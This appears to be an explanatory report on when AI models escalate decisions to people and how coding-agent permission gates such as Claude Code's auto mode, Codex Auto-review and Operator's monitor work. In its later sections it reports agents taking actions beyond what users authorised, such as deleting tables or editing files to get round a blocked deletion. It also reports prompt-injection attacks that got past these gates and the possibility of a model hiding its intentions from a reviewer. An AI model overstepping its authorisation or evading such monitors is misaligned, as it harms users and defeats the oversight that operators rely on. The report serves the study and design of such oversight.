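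A single number only roughly describes when these models escalate, because some did not escalate steadily less often as the accuracy figure rose. Escalation also depended on the kind of decision. On dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, the six models tested escalated between 68% and 98% of the time, and the accuracy figure made little difference.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the accuracy figure from the prompt and compared each model's escalation rate with its fitted line. If the line crosses 50% at an accuracy of 81%, for example, a model that escalates half the cases without a figure is behaving as if it were 81% accurate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 (66%) of 304 combinations of model and case type. Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. The method assumes that a model's own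 estimate of its accuracy affects escalation in the same way as a figure in the prompt, which the experiment did not test.

An overconfident model doesn't necessarily have a low threshold. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate and one of the two highest thresholds. An operator therefore has to measure both for each model it considers.

### Stating the costs

The obvious remedy is to tell the model what errors and reviews cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added a sentence to the prompt saying that acting on a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. They kept the accuracy figure in the prompt and counted how often two models made the choice that a 75% threshold requires.

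| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither change helped much alone. Reasoning made its predictions more accurate but also made it act too often. GPT-5-mini used the stated costs even without extra reasoning, perhaps because its lowest setting still allows some reasoning. Even in the best condition, GPT-5-mini chose wrongly about one time in eight, although the prompt contained both numbers needed for the calculation.

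Fine-tuning almost eliminated these mistakes. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy figure from the prompt, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalating if the result was above 1. The examples covered three of the four main tasks and cost ratios from 2 to 50. The trained model chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases, including cases about films, which were not in its training examples.

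Without the accuracy figure, the share of correct choices fell to about 84% on the hotel and loan cases. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but with a made-up accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. If an error costs 20 times as much as a review and the made-up accuracy is 80%, the expected cost of acting is 20 × 20% = 4 times the cost of a review, so the model escalates, which is nearly always right at that ratio. At a ratio of 4, acting appears to cost only 0.8 times as much as a review, so the model acts whether or not its real accuracy justifies it, and only 48% to 68% of its choices were correct.

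The training taught the model to calculate costs but not to estimate its own accuracy. If a post-hoc rule or a probe has to supply the accuracy estimate anyway, a line of ordinary code can calculate the costs without fine-tuning.

### Confidence targets in the prompt

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a similar instruction for tests of language models. The instructions state a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so the penalty is 3 at a target of 75% and 19 at 95%. Subtracting 1 from every score gives 0 for a right answer, −1 for abstaining, and −4 or −20 for a wrong answer, which matches the lender's two cost ratios.

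Such penalties often have little effect on how often models abstain. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models penalties ranging from 0.1 to 100, and the models abstained about equally often at all of them. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence in deciding made almost no difference. One of the ten, GPT-5-mini, had responded to stated penalties in the escalation tests, probably because those prompts also included an accuracy figure.

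The researchers then used ordinary code to decide whether to answer, by comparing each model's stated confidence with the right threshold. They tested this on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, with penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled by the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models improved, but none scored above zero, which a model could get by never answering. The models' confidence estimates were still much too high.

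The wording of the instruction also affects when a model defers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a 2026 paper on abstention, researchers told models to defer to a stronger model if their confidence was below a stated threshold. The prompt they used for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which deferred on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma deferred on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. A lender that changes 75% to 95% in a prompt therefore has to check that the model's behaviour has changed.

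Developers can train a model to follow these targets more reliably. He and colleagues did so after other researchers had tried and failed, and they traced the earlier failure to a common step in reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times. Training subtracts the average reward across those attempts from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary.

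Suppose half the attempts are wrong and the other half abstain. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer earns −3 and an abstention earns 0. The average reward is −1.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives adjusted rewards of −1 and +1. With a target of 95%, the rewards are −19 and 0, but the adjusted rewards are again −1 and +1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between the two targets.

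He and colleagues dropped the division. High targets could then dominate training, because the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100%. To prevent this, they gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets during training. For any one target, they multiplied all the rewards by the same factor, so the best policy was still to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeded the target.

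They trained a model with 4 billion parameters in this way and tested it on eight sets of questions. When they raised the accuracy target from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still 9 points below the target. It met every target on school maths problems, but on a set of hard factual questions its accuracy fell short by an average of 38 points.

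Accuracy above the target doesn't prove that the model applies the right threshold. If the model is certain to be right on half the cases it handles and has a 60% chance of being right on each of the others, its accuracy is 80%. That meets a target of 75%, although the model should have sent the 60% cases to a reviewer.

He and colleagues also compared their method, which trains the target into the model, with an outside threshold on the confidence stated by a model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward for honest confidence. The score rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones according to the target. The outside threshold did better with the 4-billion-parameter model, and the trained-in target did better with a 30-billion-parameter one. Either can work, but with a trained-in target the operator depends on the developer to provide the training.

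### Reviewers' time and fatigue

A threshold of 95% may also create more work than the reviewers can do. On the ten invented loans, the number of reviews would rise from three to nine. If the staff have time for only three, the lender's best option is still to send them the three least certain loans. The higher cost of errors is then a reason to hire more reviewers. If the stated confidence is accurate, a fourth review, of the loan at 78%, would cost $50 and avoid an expected loss of 22% × $1,000 = $220.

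Alves and colleagues designed their system, DeCCaF, around such limits. One model estimates the chance that a transaction is fraudulent, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. An optimiser then assigns the cases to minimise the expected cost of errors without exceeding any analyst's limit. The operator enters the limits when the system runs, so nobody has to retrain it when an analyst is away. In tests with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%.

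A workload limit like this assumes that reviewers are as reliable on their last case as on their first. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when 50 was typical. Their system, FALCON, counts how many cases it has sent to the reviewer, and late in a session it may decide a hard case itself that it would have deferred earlier. With simulated reviewers, it was more accurate than methods that assume constant performance, at the same coverage (the share of cases the AI decides itself). But FALCON is trained with limits on how many cases to defer, so a new limit would require more training.

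Reviewer fatigue can cancel out the lender's reason for raising the threshold. At a cost ratio of 20, the threshold is q − 5%, where q is the probability that the reviewer is right. The threshold is 95% with a perfect reviewer, but if overwork reduces the reviewer's accuracy to 80%, it falls to 75%, the lender's original threshold.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect for a person who reviews a coding agent's actions. The reviewer is always right up to a certain number of reviews, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore catches only half of the dangerous actions by the 50th review. Turan varied how many of 125 actions the system escalated:

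| Reviews before fatigue starts | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was less safe than escalating about two thirds of the actions. It also helped attackers. With a capacity of 25, an attacker who hid one malicious action behind 50 routine ones succeeded 40% of the time when the system escalated 88% of routine actions, and never succeeded when it escalated 26%.

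These results follow from the fatigue curve that Turan assumed, and nobody has fitted that curve to people who review agents. The actions were also deliberately difficult, which raises the miss rates. The simulation is a good reason to measure reviewers' accuracy at different workloads, but operators can't use it to choose an escalation rate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests measuring this accuracy by planting known errors in an agent's output and seeing whether the reviewers catch them.

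### Operators and developers

The argument for letting the operator set the threshold is that the operator knows what errors cost and how many reviewers are available. A developer can't know that a lender's errors have become five times as expensive or that two of its reviewers are on leave. Kalai and colleagues also say that the right penalty for errors depends on the application and its users.

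There may be no single correct standard for a developer to build in. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing different reviewers. It labelled 45 safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 safe as a pragmatic one. Real reviewers may differ by more or less than this, but the gap shows how much a label can depend on tolerance for risk.

However, an operator's costs may leave out harm to other people. Suppose that wrongly refusing a loan costs the lender $200 in lost business and the applicant $800. The cost ratio is 4 for the lender alone, but 20 for the lender and applicant together. The lender has no financial reason to raise its threshold above 75%, even though 95% would be better overall.

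Operators can also weaken human review by how they evaluate reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that productivity targets can discourage reviewers from looking closely, and recommends rewarding careful oversight instead. A lender could set its threshold at 95% and still get little protection if it judges reviewers by how many loans they clear per hour.

A developer can limit the damage by setting a floor, a minimum threshold that operators can raise but not lower. A floor of 100% for deleting a database table, for example, would send every deletion to a person. But a high floor on all decisions would waste money for operators whose errors cost little. If an error costs four times as much as a $50 review, a 95% floor would send a loan decision with 90% confidence to review, spending $50 to avoid an expected loss of $20. The extra reviews could also tire the reviewers and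 make them miss more important errors. Floors are therefore easier to justify for a few irreversible actions than for every decision.

Developers also have an interest in where the threshold is set, since customers may prefer a model that interrupts them less. Developers can also change a threshold unintentionally. An operator that left the decision to the model and replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would have moved its threshold from 91% to 53% without editing anything. A floor that exists only in a model's training could also disappear when the model is replaced.

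*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) makes separate recommendations for the developers and operators of agents, and both have work to do on the threshold. A developer can publish how often each new model escalates at several stated cost ratios. The operator still has to rerun a fixed set of its own cases before switching models, because DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that a model's bias can change direction from one kind of case to another.

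## What coding agents that use both designs show

Some coding agents combine a separate gate with the acting model's own decisions to stop and ask. A well-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026 and made the default for most subscribers in August. Claude Code used to ask the user to approve most commands and file changes. In auto mode, a second model reviews the riskier actions instead, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user only if the second model keeps blocking actions.

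### The path of an action

Suppose a user asks Claude to tidy a database, and Claude proposes a command that deletes an old table. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and the product's current documentation, the proposal can go through five steps:

1. The software checks fixed rules set by the user or an administrator. A matching rule can allow the command, forbid it or require a person's approval.
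2. If no rule settles the matter, most read-only actions and file edits inside the project folder go ahead. The user can review the edits later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
3. Almost everything else goes to a classifier, including the command to delete the table. A quick first pass leans towards blocking. If it flags the command, a second pass reasons about it and decides.
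4. If the classifier blocks the command, Claude receives the reason. It then tries a safer approach, such as renaming the table, or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again.

The classifier sees the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's prose or the tool results. Anthropic removes the prose so that Claude can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the results so that a hostile note in a file can't reach it. This may also remove the only evidence of who owns the table, if that evidence is in a search result. When Anthropic included the prose and results, the classifier did worse on actions that went beyond the user's request. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

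The classifier is a general-purpose model (originally Claude Sonnet 4.6, now Claude Sonnet 5 by default) that follows a written prompt. It isn't a rejector trained by learning to defer, so the consistency proofs don't apply to it, and it doesn't estimate how well the user would judge the command. Because it is also a Claude model, it may share some of the agent's false beliefs, although the action isn't presented to it as its own work.

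According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask for clarification, so the company's figures on how often Claude stops by itself may not apply in this mode. The classifier can't replace Claude's clarifying questions, because it can block the deletion of a table but can't ask which table the user meant.

### Who controls the settings

| Who | What they control |
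|---|---|
| Anthropic | The classifier's fixed instructions and default rules, and the limits of three and 20 blocks, which nobody else can change |
| Administrators | Whether auto mode is available, which commands are always forbidden, and which services the classifier trusts |
| Users | Which mode a session runs in, and their own additions to the rules and the list of trusted services |

Administrators and users write the classifier's rules in ordinary language. The rules have no numerical threshold to raise when errors become more serious, so people have to add or remove kinds of action. An exception or a specific request from the user overrides a soft block. For example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise Claude to overwrite the project's shared history, but an explicit request to do so does. A hard block applies whatever the user says.

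Anthropic warns that a developer's exception can override an organisation's soft block. An administrator who wants a restriction that developers can't override, such as a ban on deleting tables, should use a fixed rule that applies before the classifier. But fixed rules match the text of a command, so they can miss the same command written in another form. The classifier ignores exceptions stored in a project's files, because otherwise a downloaded project could include exceptions that allow dangerous commands.

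### False alarms and misses

Anthropic tested the classifier on its employees' real actions and on invented attempts to leak data.

| Test | First pass only | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that overstepped the user's request | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 invented data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass reduces false alarms but lets through more dangerous actions. With ten dangerous actions for every 10,000 harmless ones, it would prevent about 810 false alarms and let through about one more dangerous action. This is worthwhile if a dangerous action does less harm than roughly 800 false alarms. A false alarm does little harm here because Claude can usually retry without taking any of the user's time.

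Because the test included only 52 actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but mistakenly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

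### Why another test found an 81% miss rate

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests that were often vague about what Claude could change. One request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". It authorised Claude to cancel one job, but not another with an almost identical name. The other tasks involved deleting old branches of code, restarting services and deleting stored files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the request authorised:

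| Type of action | Unsafe actions blocked | Unsafe actions allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 0 | 51 | 100% |
| Actions that the classifier reviewed | 27 | 64 | 70.3% |
| All | 27 | 115 | 81.0% |

The classifier missed the file edits because auto mode allows such edits without review. When Claude couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the project file that listed the stored files. Even if the classifier had reviewed these edits and missed the same share of them as of the other actions, its overall miss rate would still have been about 70%.

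Most of the difference from Anthropic's 17% therefore comes from the kind of request. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, which is why they say the two rates aren't comparable. The classifier doesn't receive the search results that might show who owns each job, and a command to cancel one named job looks routine.

The classifier blocked 30% of the unsafe actions it reviewed and 32% of the safe ones, so it didn't tell them apart on these tasks. Claude's repeated attempts at blocked commands inflate the 32% figure somewhat. Even so, a stricter classifier would have blocked more safe actions as well as more unsafe ones. Auto mode raised the share of tasks that Claude completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

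The April 2026 results come from tests that used simulated systems and one Claude model. Claude Opus judged which actions were safe and agreed with a human on 44 of 50. But vague requests do cause damage in real systems. Anthropic's incident log includes a case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches. A later benchmark, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), bases its 69 underspecified tasks on documented risks and incidents, including GitLab's deletion of a production database in 2017.

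### Harm that the command doesn't show

A command can also do damage that isn't apparent from its text or the user's request. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to update a database by running "make migrate". That command runs a project script that also deletes three tables, and auto mode allowed it.

On 102 tasks with harmful behaviour hidden in a tool, 62.7% of auto mode runs ended in harm, compared with 71.6% for an agent with no approval system. On 682 more varied tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash and the classifier was GPT-5.6 Luna, so these figures don't describe auto mode with Anthropic's models. The runs without approval also used different agent software, which may explain some of the gap.

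Wu and colleagues' own gate, Caper, runs each command in an isolated environment and records what it changes. A language model reads this record and decides whether to keep or undo the changes. In the database example, the record showed the database had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB, so Caper blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part that updated the database.

When Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code, using the same models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-tool tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the others. Giving Caper's reviewer a record of the commands' effects also reduced the share of harmless hidden-tool tasks in which it blocked commands from 61.8% to 1.0%. Changing the threshold for blocking commands cannot reduce both missed harm and false alarms.

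Caper can't undo an effect that leaves the isolated environment, such as a message sent over the internet, so Wu and colleagues tested it with the network switched off. A malicious tool could also act harmlessly during the trial run and do its damage later. They didn't test attackers who adapt in this way.

### Codex's Auto-review

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gate in OpenAI's Codex. Codex works in a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses it can reach. If it needs to go beyond these limits, it requests permission, and a separate agent approves or refuses. Trębacz and colleagues argue for separating the acting agent from the approving one because a model optimised to finish tasks is under pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle.

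Trębacz and colleagues give an illustration from use inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three, so the user received three requests instead of 720. The reviewer also refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped. Actions inside the sandbox never reach the reviewer, just as most file edits never reach auto mode's classifier. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox or make a harmful request look harmless.

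Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of both products against prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the test from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 attacks ten times each:

| Agent | Successful attacks, gate off | Successful attacks, gate on |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% | 0% |

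The gate appears to help Codex a great deal, but the setting without the gate also removes the sandbox, so the test can't separate their effects. The Claude models resisted almost every attack on their own, so the gate had almost nothing to stop. Auto mode's perfect score is therefore mainly evidence about the acting models.

That score is also weak evidence about other kinds of attacks. The attacks' designers had tuned them on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, not against auto mode. Each attack was repeated ten times, but the sample had only 72 different attacks. Even if 4% of all such attacks could succeed, a sample of that size would include none of those about 5% of the time. OpenAI has also released a new version of Auto-review since the test. Willison (2026), an independent commentator, asked for more outside confirmation. Crosley (2026), in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*,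 describes a researcher's attacks from August that got past auto mode in three or four of every five attempts, though the researcher made very few.

Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, insert invented attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

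### Operator's confirmations and monitor

Operator, an earlier product that OpenAI released in January 2025, relied more on the acting model to ask the user. It used a web browser to do tasks such as shopping and managing email. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that, without safeguards, the model made 13 errors on 100 typical tasks. Five were irreversible or possibly severe, including an email sent to the wrong person.

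OpenAI therefore had the model ask for confirmation before important steps such as sending an email or completing a purchase. On 607 test tasks, the model asked in 92% of cases that required confirmation. OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. But the 92% measures how often the model asked, not how often users noticed that something was wrong.

A separate monitor watched for prompt injection and could pause the agent. It caught 76 of 77 attacks and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens (0.34%). At that rate, if false alarms are independent, a task with 100 harmless screens has about a 29% chance of at least one. After testers found new attacks, OpenAI raised the share the monitor caught from 79% to 99% in a day.

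OpenAI's Operator had a "watch mode" that paused the agent on sensitive sites, such as email, if the user became inactive or left the page. This could establish that the user was present, but not that they were checking the agent's work. OpenAI kept the same safeguards when it moved Operator to its o3 model in May 2025 (OpenAI, 2025).

### When the reviewer isn't paying attention

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to measure how well people check an agent. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

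Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which makes it possible to work out what other arrangements would have caught:

| What it takes to stop a command | Commands stopped, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| The tester refuses | 143 (13.6%) |
| Auto mode blocks | 937 (89.0%) |
| Either one objects | 943 (89.6%) |
| Auto mode objects and the tester agrees | 137 (13.0%) |

The last row describes a system that sends each command it flags to a person for a final decision. If the testers had answered the same way, this system would have let through 800 dangerous commands that auto mode would have blocked by itself. Deferring to an inattentive person can therefore be worse than not deferring, so the rule that the expert must be better than the model also applies to a gate.

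Inattention also makes reviews worthwhile less often. If running a dangerous command is 20 times as bad as requesting a review, asking a perfect reviewer is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. With a reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, that chance has to be above 37%. If running a dangerous command is less than about seven times as bad as requesting a review, asking this reviewer is never worthwhile.

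The study probably exaggerates the gap between people and auto mode in ordinary use. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. The commands were clearly dangerous from their text alone, which makes them easier to catch for a classifier that reads commands. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. The testers also had to answer many routine prompts. Someone who receives three requests in 10,000 actions, as in OpenAI's illustration, may review them much more carefully.

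Anthropic found a smaller gap in real use. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, a model classified 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But users chose their own mode, so people who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't give the overall rate of harm in either mode.

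Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of its permission prompts. Plans may just need changes more often, since most prompts are for safe commands. But a user who would click through a prompt to delete a database table may object to the same deletion in a plan, before Claude has done any of the work.
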